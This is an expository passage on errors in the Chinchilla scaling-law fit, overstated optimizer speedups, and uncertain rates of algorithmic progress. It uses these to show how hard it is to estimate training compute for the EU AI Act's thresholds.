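Luccioni and colleagues found that the share of notable models with published energy or emissions figures peaked at 10% in 2022 and then fell. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) finds such figures for less than 0.2% of more than two million entries on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and some of those figures are wrong.

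Outsiders have become more careful about measuring their own errors. *Hugging Carbon* tests its estimates by treating known details as missing, and finds that 90% of the estimates made from minimal information are within about a factor of two. This test measures the error caused by missing information. It would not catch a mistake like the one in 2019, when the estimators had the correct number of steps but misjudged what happened in each step.

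## The Chinchilla scaling law: errors found when the data were refitted

An outsider who knows a model's size but not how much text it was trained on can estimate the amount by assuming about 20 tokens per parameter. This rule of thumb comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, which the AI laboratory DeepMind published in 2022. Other researchers later found that one of the three calculations behind the law was wrong and implied about 70 tokens per parameter.

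### The formula and the question it answers

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer should split a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer who doubles the parameters has to halve the tokens. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and described their loss with the formula

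loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens. Researchers choose the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) so that the formula matches the measured losses as closely as possible.

Replacing D with C/(6N) and finding the N that gives the lowest loss yields the best split. The best model size then grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and the best amount of data grows as C^(1−a). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5. With a hundred times the compute, the best model then has ten times the parameters and is trained on ten times the tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same.

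Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a, the exponent relating the best model size to training compute, in three ways. Finding the lowest loss reached at each level of compute gave 0.50. Comparing models of different sizes trained with equal compute gave 0.49. Fitting a formula for loss to all the runs gave 0.46. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%.

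### Why OpenAI's 2020 law gave a different answer

Two years earlier, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) had put the exponent a at 0.73. Under that law, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times the data, whereas DeepMind's law would increase both 3.2 times. Developers had followed the OpenAI law. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to DeepMind's law was equivalent to a 1.75- to 4-fold increase in compute, depending on the model's size.

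Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower this rate gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every model, so the rate had barely fallen by the end of shorter runs.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), using more than 900 training runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first imitated the 2020 set-up and then changed one choice at a time.

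| Set-up, in the order tested | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 study | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Lowering the learning rate over each run's actual length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 to 0.52 |

The starting value is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to account for batch size, the number of tokens processed in each step.

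The last layer turns the model's internal values into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It uses much of a small model's compute but little of a large one's, so leaving it out made the compute count about 10% too low for the larger models and about 90% too low for the smallest. The warm-up, the opening phase of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted 3,000 steps in the 2020 study. That is about 1.6 billion tokens, at least as many as some small models should have needed for their whole training. The long warm-up made small models seem to need more data than they did, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly with compute. The fixed batch size also hurt the small models, because it left them only a few hundred steps.

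DeepMind's explanation was mostly wrong. Matching the learning rate to the length of the run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and tuned models reached 0.50 without lowering the learning rate during training.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used algebra to explain most of the difference between the two laws. In their 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models of the same sizes, left out the same parameters, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five models with up to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

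By their approximation, embeddings make up half of a model with 20 million parameters but only about 0.3% of one with 70 billion. The choice of whether to count embeddings hardly changes the parameter count of a large model, but it distorted the forecast for large models because that forecast was extrapolated from small ones.

Pearce and Song attribute much of the gap to how parameters were counted. Porian and colleagues also attribute a large part of it to the warm-up, partly because they set out to explain the original exponent of 0.88 as well as the adjusted 0.73. Both papers support an exponent close to 0.50. The evidence from Porian and colleagues is stronger because they trained much larger models than Pearce and Song and did not start from DeepMind's formula. They tuned their settings at 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio, but they think the effect was small.

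### Refitting the data from a figure

DeepMind's formula fit gave an exponent of 0.46, with an 80% confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and two colleagues from Epoch AI judged this interval implausibly narrow. They recovered the data from a figure in DeepMind's paper, where each dot's position showed the model size and compute of one training run and its colour showed the loss. They extracted 245 runs, set aside five with unusually high losses, and fitted the formula again.

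| | DeepMind's fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent a | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The refit's confidence interval for a is about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as DeepMind's. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of runs, so Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that DeepMind, which probably had fewer than 500 runs, would have needed about 600,000 to justify its interval.

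After the first version of the replication appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of DeepMind's lead authors, explained the mistake on Twitter. A fitting routine adjusts the constants step by step and stops when further steps bring almost no improvement. DeepMind's code averaged the error over the runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the routine stopped too early. The same fault produced the narrow interval, because DeepMind had estimated its uncertainty by repeating the fit on random samples of the runs. Each repetition stopped close to where it started, so the results hardly differed.

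Rounding made the published formula less accurate. The paper prints β as 0.28, but comments left in its source file give 0.2849. For Chinchilla, this difference raises the predicted loss by about 1%. According to the refitted formula, lowering the loss of a model like Chinchilla by 1% takes about twice the compute. Anyone who uses the published formula to convert a difference in loss into a saving in compute can therefore turn a small error in loss into a large error in compute.

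DeepMind trained Chinchilla with 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the two methods that did not use the formula, and the refit supports the same ratio. The mistake therefore did not harm the model, but it could have misled people who used the published constants.

The corrected fit is still uncertain at the scale regulators care about. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the optimal ratio for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, could be between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter. The best model trained with that much compute could therefore have between about 650 billion and 2 trillion parameters.

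The refit also has weaknesses. The colours in the figure reveal the loss only to within about 0.01, and Shape of Code's blog post *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports errors in the extraction. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) analysed the recovered data with a neural network instead of the formula and got an exponent of 0.48, close to the refit's. This checks the fitting but not the extraction, since both analyses use the same recovered data. The new training runs by Porian and colleagues are better evidence that the true exponent is near 0.5.

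### Which errors matter

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found a further problem in DeepMind's list of models. They recalculated the parameter counts of 50 models from the number and width of their layers. The standard calculation differed from the published count for every model, by 7.4% on average and at most 15.2%. Another calculation, which assumes five blocks of attention parameters per layer instead of the usual four, reproduced the published count for 44 of the 50.

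Schaeffer and colleagues then refitted the formula with each version of the parameter counts, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed close to 20. They also tested the effect of deliberate errors. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but not its trend with compute. Adding the same number of parameters to every model made the ratio rise or fall with compute, because a fixed amount is a larger share of a small model's count. Leaving out embeddings in the 2020 study had a similar effect. A 15% error can therefore do little harm if it affects all models alike, but an error mostly confined to small models can make forecasts for large ones much less accurate.

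The fitted formula also depends on which models are used to fit it. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) refitted the recovered Chinchilla data and two other sets of runs. The best ratio for large compute budgets came out below 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only models with at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only models with at least 22. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds that formulas fitted to runs at a single ratio predict the loss at other ratios poorly.

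Li and colleagues also surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that many lacked the details a reader would need to catch an error like DeepMind's without recreating the analysis. Only 19 provided their analysis code, 23 did not describe how they optimized the fit, and 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or FLOP. Only 13 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

The best balance between model size and training data may also depend on the text used for training. The Chinese company DeepSeek measured exponents of 0.45, 0.52 and 0.58 on three data sets, according to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which finds systematic biases in the method of comparing models with equal compute. After a hundredfold increase in compute, the highest and lowest exponents would give ratios of data to model size that differ by a factor of about three. DeepSeek attributed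 the differences to data quality, while Porian and colleagues suspect that the highest value came from repeating a small data set.

The formula itself may be too simple. *Skaling* (2026) used training runs with little compute to predict the loss of runs with much more. The Chinchilla formula's predictions were off by about 2.3% on average, nearly four times the error of a newer formula, and were least accurate near the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters.

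### What the ratio does to a compute estimate

Suppose that a developer releases a dense model with 200 billion parameters and does not disclose the number of training tokens. An outsider who assumes 20 tokens per parameter gets 4 trillion tokens and

6 × 200 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is less than half of the EU's higher threshold. With 70 tokens per parameter, the estimate is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. The model size is the same in both cases, and the whole difference comes from a fitting routine that stopped too early.

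| Tokens per parameter | Where the ratio comes from | Estimate for 200 billion parameters (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | GPT-3 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| 20 | Chinchilla and the refit | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| 39 | Llama 3.1 405B | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| 70 | DeepMind's faulty fit | 1.7 × 10^25 |

The model would cross the EU threshold at about 42 tokens per parameter, only slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

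DeepMind's own paper also gives conflicting estimates of the compute at which 280 billion parameters is the best model size. The two methods that do not use the formula give 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP, which are on opposite sides of the EU threshold, and the formula gives 3.52 × 10^25. For 175 billion parameters, the paper lists 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP and 12 trillion tokens, but training on that many tokens would take 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. The listed compute appears to be a misprint, and it puts the model below the threshold instead of above it.

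Even with the corrected fit, 20 tokens per parameter is not a safe assumption about how a model was trained. The rule describes the split between parameters and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, and developers often have other aims. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, many deliberately train a small model on far more data than the rule suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run. Assuming 20 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B gives an estimate of 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about half of Meta's reported figure.

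The error can be much larger for small models. The 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's examples was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. The rule of thumb would put its training compute at 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about 3,000 times too low. That estimate is far below the EU's lower threshold, which the model exceeds. A regulator therefore needs the number of training tokens from the developer, because it can't be worked out even from a perfectly fitted scaling law.

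## New optimizers: claimed speedups that shrank under equal tuning

A small difference in loss can become a large difference in the compute a new training method appears to save, as happened with the rounding error in the Chinchilla formula. Optimizers are a good test case because several teams have rerun the comparisons. Developers have often reported that their new optimizers halve training compute, but in the most detailed retest, the best saving was about 30% for the smallest models and 10% for the largest.

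### What an optimizer does

An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient, which the backward pass computes, into changes to the parameters. The simplest rule moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, by a distance proportional to its gradient and the learning rate.

AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that large, erratic gradients don't produce correspondingly large steps. It also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which researchers call weight decay.

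AdamW updates each parameter separately. Sophia, from 2023, does too, but adjusts its steps to an estimate of how sharply the loss curves. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, and SOAP treat a layer's parameters together as a matrix. A few directions usually dominate the update to such a matrix, and Muon evens out their sizes so that the weaker directions have more effect.

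### How researchers measure a speedup

A speedup, or compute-equivalent gain, is the baseline's compute divided by the new method's when both reach the same loss. When both methods train the same model, compute is proportional to tokens, so researchers usually compare token counts. If AdamW needs 28 billion tokens to reach the loss that Muon reaches with 20 billion, Muon's speedup is 1.4.

Researchers rarely train the baseline until it reaches exactly the same loss. They fit a curve of the baseline's loss against its tokens and read off the number of tokens that matches the new method's result. This conversion magnifies small differences. Suppose that B/D^β, the data term in the Chinchilla formula, is 0.25 for the baseline, β is 0.3, and the new method's loss is lower by δ. To catch up, the baseline has to multiply its tokens by

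speedup = (0.25 / (0.25 − δ))^(1/0.3)

A loss difference (δ) of 0.01 gives a speedup of 15%, and a difference of 0.04 gives a speedup of about 80%. The models in these tests have a total loss of around 3, so the larger difference is little more than 1% of the total.

Poor tuning easily causes differences of this size. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters 20 times with AdamW, changing one setting at a time. Their chosen settings gave a loss of 2.905. Doubling the learning rate raised it by 0.011, and removing weight decay raised it by 0.041. Someone who compared a new optimizer with AdamW without weight decay would find an apparent speedup of about 1.8 times, even if the new optimizer were no better than well-tuned AdamW. The same gap gives a speedup of about 1.5 times with the constants that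 Wen and colleagues fitted to their own AdamW runs, so the estimate also depends on the curve used to convert loss into speedup.

Token counts also omit the optimizer's own computation, as does the formula 6 × N × D. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained two very small language models, with 18 and 34 million parameters. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW from the same number of tokens, but AdamW reached a lower loss in the same amount of time. Muon's updates took 56 to 63% of the training time, against about 9% for AdamW. The researchers used a basic version of Muon on a single chip, and Wen and colleagues cite evidence that good software can reduce the overhead to under 10%. An overhead close to 10% is small next to a 2× speedup but would cancel a 1.1× speedup.

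### Eleven optimizers under equal tuning

Wen and colleagues tested AdamW and ten alternatives, including Muon, SOAP and Sophia, on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one, two, four and eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data.

The researchers tuned the optimizers in three phases. In the first, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did, for each of six combinations of model size and data. In the second, they covered six more combinations but retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. In the third, they fitted formulas to the best settings found so far and used the formulas to predict good settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, which they trained with only four of the optimizers.

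The largest speedup was 1.4, for the smallest model, well short of 2. Matrix-based optimizers such as Muon and SOAP reached about 1.3 on the models with 300 and 520 million parameters, and about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At that size, they were no longer clearly better than NAdamW, a slight modification of AdamW. Muon also averaged 67.0 on ten benchmarks at that size, against 67.2 for AdamW.

A regulator would halve the EU's higher threshold to adjust for a 2x speedup, but would lower it only to 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP for a 1.1x speedup.

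The figure of 1.1 is uncertain. With the most training data, the 1.2-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.748 with Muon and 2.752 with AdamW. The 0.004 difference is barely larger than the 0.003 that Wen and colleagues treated as negligible during tuning. The tuning was also less equal at this size than at the smaller ones. With the least data, they ran AdamW with 20 combinations of settings, Muon with two and SOAP with one. SOAP's single run ended at a loss of 2.940, well behind AdamW. SOAP was ahead with twice the data, so the predicted settings may have been a poor fit for the run with less data.

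Wen and colleagues also fitted a scaling law to each optimizer, and the two laws predict that AdamW will overtake Muon at 7 billion parameters. But the predicted difference in loss, calculated from the published constants, is only about 0.002. The laws' predictions differ from the measured losses by 0.003 to 0.005 on average, which is too large an error to determine which optimizer would be ahead.

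### A second benchmark with a different ranking

In the same month, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi published an independent comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025). They trained 2,900 models with 124 to 720 million parameters, using about 30,000 GPU-hours. For each model size, they tuned the optimizers on runs of roughly the Chinchilla length and mostly kept those settings for longer runs.

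Semenov and colleagues found that AdEMAMix and MARS, which modify AdamW without treating layers as matrices, performed best at 720 million parameters. Wen and colleagues had found that Muon and SOAP outperformed MARS. They attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, because their own batches contained at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens. But the 720-million-parameter runs used a million tokens per batch, and Wen and colleagues attribute those results to learning rates they consider too low.

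Semenov and colleagues also found that the ranking changed with the length of the run. SOAP beat AdamW up to the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, but AdamW overtook it in longer runs. In another test, they changed several settings that earlier researchers had copied from popular training software, including weight decay and the final learning rate. AdamW then beat SOAP even at the Chinchilla-optimal amount.

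Two careful benchmarks can disagree about which optimizer is best. A claim that an optimizer saves a certain share of compute is incomplete without the model size, batch size and amount of data.

### Weak baselines and unfinished runs

Much of the gap between the original claims and the retests comes from weak baselines, comparisons made before training ended, small models, and too few runs with different random seeds.

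Many researchers had taken their AdamW settings from OpenAI's published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that raising the learning rate in this recipe alone made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with about 100 million parameters. Several papers that announced twofold speedups had used this baseline or a similar one, so better tuning of AdamW could have produced the whole gain. Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because their best values differ. Lion, one of the optimizers in the test, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with about 0.1.

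The twofold speedup claimed for Sophia came from a more careful comparison. Its developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data. This made training unstable at high learning rates, so the best rate they found for AdamW was much lower than it would have been with proper shuffling. In the 2025 benchmark, Sophia gave no significant speedup for models with fewer than 500 million parameters. Three of the four researchers who ran that benchmark had co-written the Sophia paper.

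Muon's original speedup was about 1.3x, in a public contest to train a small model quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later reported a speedup of 2x. Wen and colleagues report that Moonshot used a low learning rate for AdamW, between 0.0008 and 0.0009, on models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Another company, Essential AI, later measured Muon's speedup at 1.1x to 1.2x.

Moonshot also compared the two optimizers on mixture-of-experts models before the learning rate had fully decayed. Loss usually drops quickly as the rate falls towards the end of a run, and some optimizers gain more from this than others. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times during this phase, so an optimizer ahead halfway through can finish behind. Kaddour and colleagues had warned of this in *No Train No Gain* (2023), which compared training methods, including Sophia, on older kinds of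 language model. According to Wen and colleagues, that study also found that rankings flipped as the learning rate fell and that well-tuned AdamW remained competitive.

### Small scale

The largest run in the 2025 benchmark by Wen and colleagues used about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/7,000 of the EU's higher threshold. The main dispute is whether speedups keep shrinking in larger runs.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the speedups declined in larger models because of the optimizers' settings. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on a model with 190 million parameters, then used mathematical rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay as the model grew wider. Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo kept a speedup of about 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters. The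 speedup quickly disappeared when the researchers left the settings unchanged. Muon's speedup fell below 1.1 times for the largest model when they scaled its settings by a rule that works for AdamW.

This could explain part of Wen and colleagues' result. They adjusted Muon's learning rate for larger models but kept its weight decay at 0.1. Qiu and colleagues found that keeping weight decay constant across model sizes works well for AdamW but can be far from the best choice for Muon. Their own test is also limited, because they trained every model at 20 tokens per parameter and did not check the longer runs common in practice. Their speedup also excludes the optimizer's own operations.

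A follow-up with the same lead author as the 2025 benchmark also points to weight decay. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) again measured a speedup of about 10% for standard Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. The speedup rose to 20–30% when they replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a method that holds the overall size of each matrix constant. Hyperball also improved AdamW in other tests, so Muon may not account for all of the gain. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW. But the team chose the settings for both runs by hand, and leaving out weight decay had raised AdamW's loss by the same amount in the earlier sweep.

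*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, reports the largest of these comparisons. It covers training runs of a dense model with 8 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion, of which 8 billion were active. Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW, and their advantage grew with very large batches, which let a developer spread the work over more chips. This is good evidence that the benefit persists beyond a billion parameters, although extrapolating from the 2025 benchmark might suggest that it vanishes just above that size.

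The optimizer comparison by Khona and colleagues doesn't give a reliable speedup factor, because they did not tune each optimizer separately. They set the learning rates so that every optimizer changed the parameters by a similar amount at each step, a method they took from Moonshot and that Qiu and colleagues consider wrong for Muon. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the Muon run also used batches twice as large as AdamW's and, unlike the AdamW run, increased batch size gradually at the start. The Muon version averaged 63.5 on coding benchmarks, against 59.0 for AdamW, but 80.8 on mathematics benchmarks, against 84.0 for AdamW. Even these runs used only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half of the EU's lower threshold.

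Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, with a variant of Muon. A company would be unlikely to risk such an expensive run on an optimizer it expected to be worse than AdamW. But the choice doesn't show how much compute Muon saved, because nobody trains a second trillion-parameter model with AdamW for comparison.

The evidence so far supports a real speedup from Muon, probably 1.1 to 1.4 times at around a billion parameters. The speedup at the scale of the legal thresholds is unknown. Estimates of algorithmic progress are uncertain for the same reason, since they combine the effects of many such improvements.

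### Few random seeds

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and usually the order of its training data. Repeating a run with another seed shows how much of a difference in loss is due to chance, but it doubles the compute, and researchers often skip it.

Muon's advantage per token is too consistent to be chance, at least for very small models. Akhtar and colleagues repeated each comparison with five seeds on two language and two image tasks, and Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. The difference of 0.004 at 1.2 billion parameters is less certain because Wen and colleagues list only one run for each combination of settings.

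Chance mattered more for another efficiency claim, about pre-pretraining, in which a developer briefly trains a model on an artificial language, such as sequences of nested brackets, before moving on to ordinary text. Hu and colleagues reported in 2025 that this let a one-billion-parameter model reach the same loss with 33% fewer tokens, a speedup of about 1.5 times. The figure came from a single run in English.

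Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested pre-pretraining in six European languages with three model sizes, four artificial languages and two tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). They ran each combination with three seeds. For the smallest models, pre-pretraining helped with all three seeds in 20 of the 48 combinations and hurt with all three in 6. In the other 22, changing the seed could turn a gain into a loss.

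English was the exception, with consistent gains in 7 of 8 combinations, so the original finding was not simply luck. In the other five languages, only 13 of 40 combinations gave consistent gains. Average gains were also higher with Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer than with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer. One artificial language, with 128 kinds of bracket, helped in all six languages with the Llama tokenizer.

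This retest shares some weaknesses with the optimizer studies. Riazhskykh and colleagues trained on fewer than three tokens per parameter and used the same learning rate throughout, so even the gains in English might shrink against a better-tuned baseline or in longer training. A regulator who had accepted the original 33%, which came from one run, would have had a case for lowering a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 6.7 × 10^24.

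## Algorithmic progress: the uncertain rate used to argue for moving thresholds

The usual argument for lowering a compute threshold is that training methods and data are improving, so models need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Researchers call the combined effect of these improvements algorithmic progress, and they measure it by how quickly the required compute falls.

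As long as the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, a regulator who wants to keep covering that capability has to lower the threshold at the same rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, makes this argument and adds that dangerous models may eventually need so little compute that developers can train them on small, unmonitored clusters. Article 51 of the AI Act requires updates to the threshold but specifies neither a rate nor a way to measure one.

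### A halving time from published results

The best-known rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who calculated it without training any models. They collected more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, with test results on WikiText or Penn Treebank, two long-established collections of English text. About 231 of these had all the data the calculation needed: loss, publication date, parameter count and amount of training data. They then kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more, because several similar models from one paper would have made the result look more certain than it was.

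Ho and colleagues fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which better methods make a model behave as if it were larger and had more data. A model with N parameters published in year Y counts as having

N_eff = N × e^(g × (Y − Y₀))

parameters by the standards of a reference year Y₀. The training data grow in the same way, at their own rate. The fitted rates show how quickly the parameters and tokens needed for a fixed loss fall. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two savings multiply, and the halving times combine as

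1/T_compute = 1/T_parameters + 1/T_data

Hypothetically, if the parameters needed halved every 21 months and the data every 14 months, the compute needed would halve every 8.4 months. Ho and colleagues found a halving time of 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

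The interval is wide partly because the data contain few models from before 2017. Developers also adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The choice of formula adds uncertainty too. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten best of about 90 variants, the halving time barely changed, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5–17.6 months. They warn that their method can't reliably measure progress over short periods, which is what a regulator reviewing a threshold every year would need.

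### What the interval does to a threshold

A threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP and follows a halving time of T months stands, after t months, at

10^25 × 2^(−t/T)

After two years, a halving time of 8.4 months would lower the threshold to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Ho and colleagues' rounded interval of 5 to 14 months would put it between 3.6 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24. The unrounded lower end, 4.5 months, would put it at 2.5 × 10^23, below the 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The lower end of the pooled interval, 1.5 months, would put it at 1.5 × 10^20, far below even the EU's threshold for general-purpose models.

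The error also compounds. Thresholds calculated from the two ends of the unrounded 4.5- to 14.3-month interval differ by a factor of about 13 after two years and 160 after four, so a regulator who wrote the rate into a rule would have to keep correcting it.

### Retraining the old designs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains. They ran ablation experiments on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, removing or replacing one component and measuring how much worse the model got. They expressed each result as a compute-equivalent gain, based on the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

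Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function, the step that transforms values inside each layer, gave 1.17×. A newer way of encoding the order of tokens gave 1.44×, and AdamW gave 1.67× over the simplest optimizer. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with its successor, the Transformer, gives an expected total of 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. Four changes made since the original Transformer gave 1.33× together, compared with the 3.55× expected from multiplying their separate gains.

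Gundlach and colleagues suggest that removing one component from a design built around it does more damage than removing it together with the others. Adding up efficiency claims from separate papers would then overstate the total gain. The combined gains are also uncertain because they come from curves fitted across model sizes. Individual training runs give 5.9× instead of 7.9× for one combined gain, and 2.7× instead of 1.33× for another.

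The total gain at this small scale stays below 100×, even with generous allowances for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs. Ho and colleagues had extrapolated their rate to a gain of about 22,000×, but cautioned that they had not observed gains of even 10,000× in their data.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at a loss of 4.4. They extrapolated this to about 77× at 2017 compute levels and 352× at the 2023 level, which they set at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's gain at only 7.2×, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

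The switch from OpenAI's scaling law to DeepMind's contributes another 3.7×, and everything else contributes about 2.6×. The total is 3,360× between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1× a year. The 3.7× comes from DeepMind's published constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues had already corrected in a refit. Using the refitted constants reduces it to about 2.4×, but lowers the yearly rate only to 2.0×.

The extrapolation is a much larger source of error. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curve by five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two curves' exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The upper figure exceeds the 22,000× they set out to explain.

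### Why one rate does not fit every developer

If efficiency gains grow with compute, developers with larger compute budgets see faster algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of new methods made training perhaps 20× more efficient at 10^16 FLOP, and thousands of times more efficient for developers with the largest budgets.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. In one example, a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, because larger models gain more from the Transformer design. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, the same models have a constant 2× advantage, so the growth rate is zero.

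For a legal threshold, algorithmic progress is best measured from the methods developers were using when lawmakers chose the number. When the AI Act became law in 2024, large developers had long been using the Transformer, and DeepMind's scaling law was two years old. If an estimated rate of progress comes mostly from those two changes, it is weak evidence of how far the compute needed for a given capability has fallen since the Act became law.

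Developers also differ in how efficiently they use training compute at any one time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark. Progress shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5× between the first and last parts of that period, or roughly 3.5× a year. But the most efficient developer, Microsoft, was about 61 times as efficient as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

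Some of these differences may arise because Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as 6 × N × D, which leaves out the compute used for any larger model that generated training text for a smaller one. The differences still matter to a regulator, because a threshold lowered at the average rate would miss capable models from the most efficient developers. The least compute used to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold over the period among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

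### Estimates from 2026

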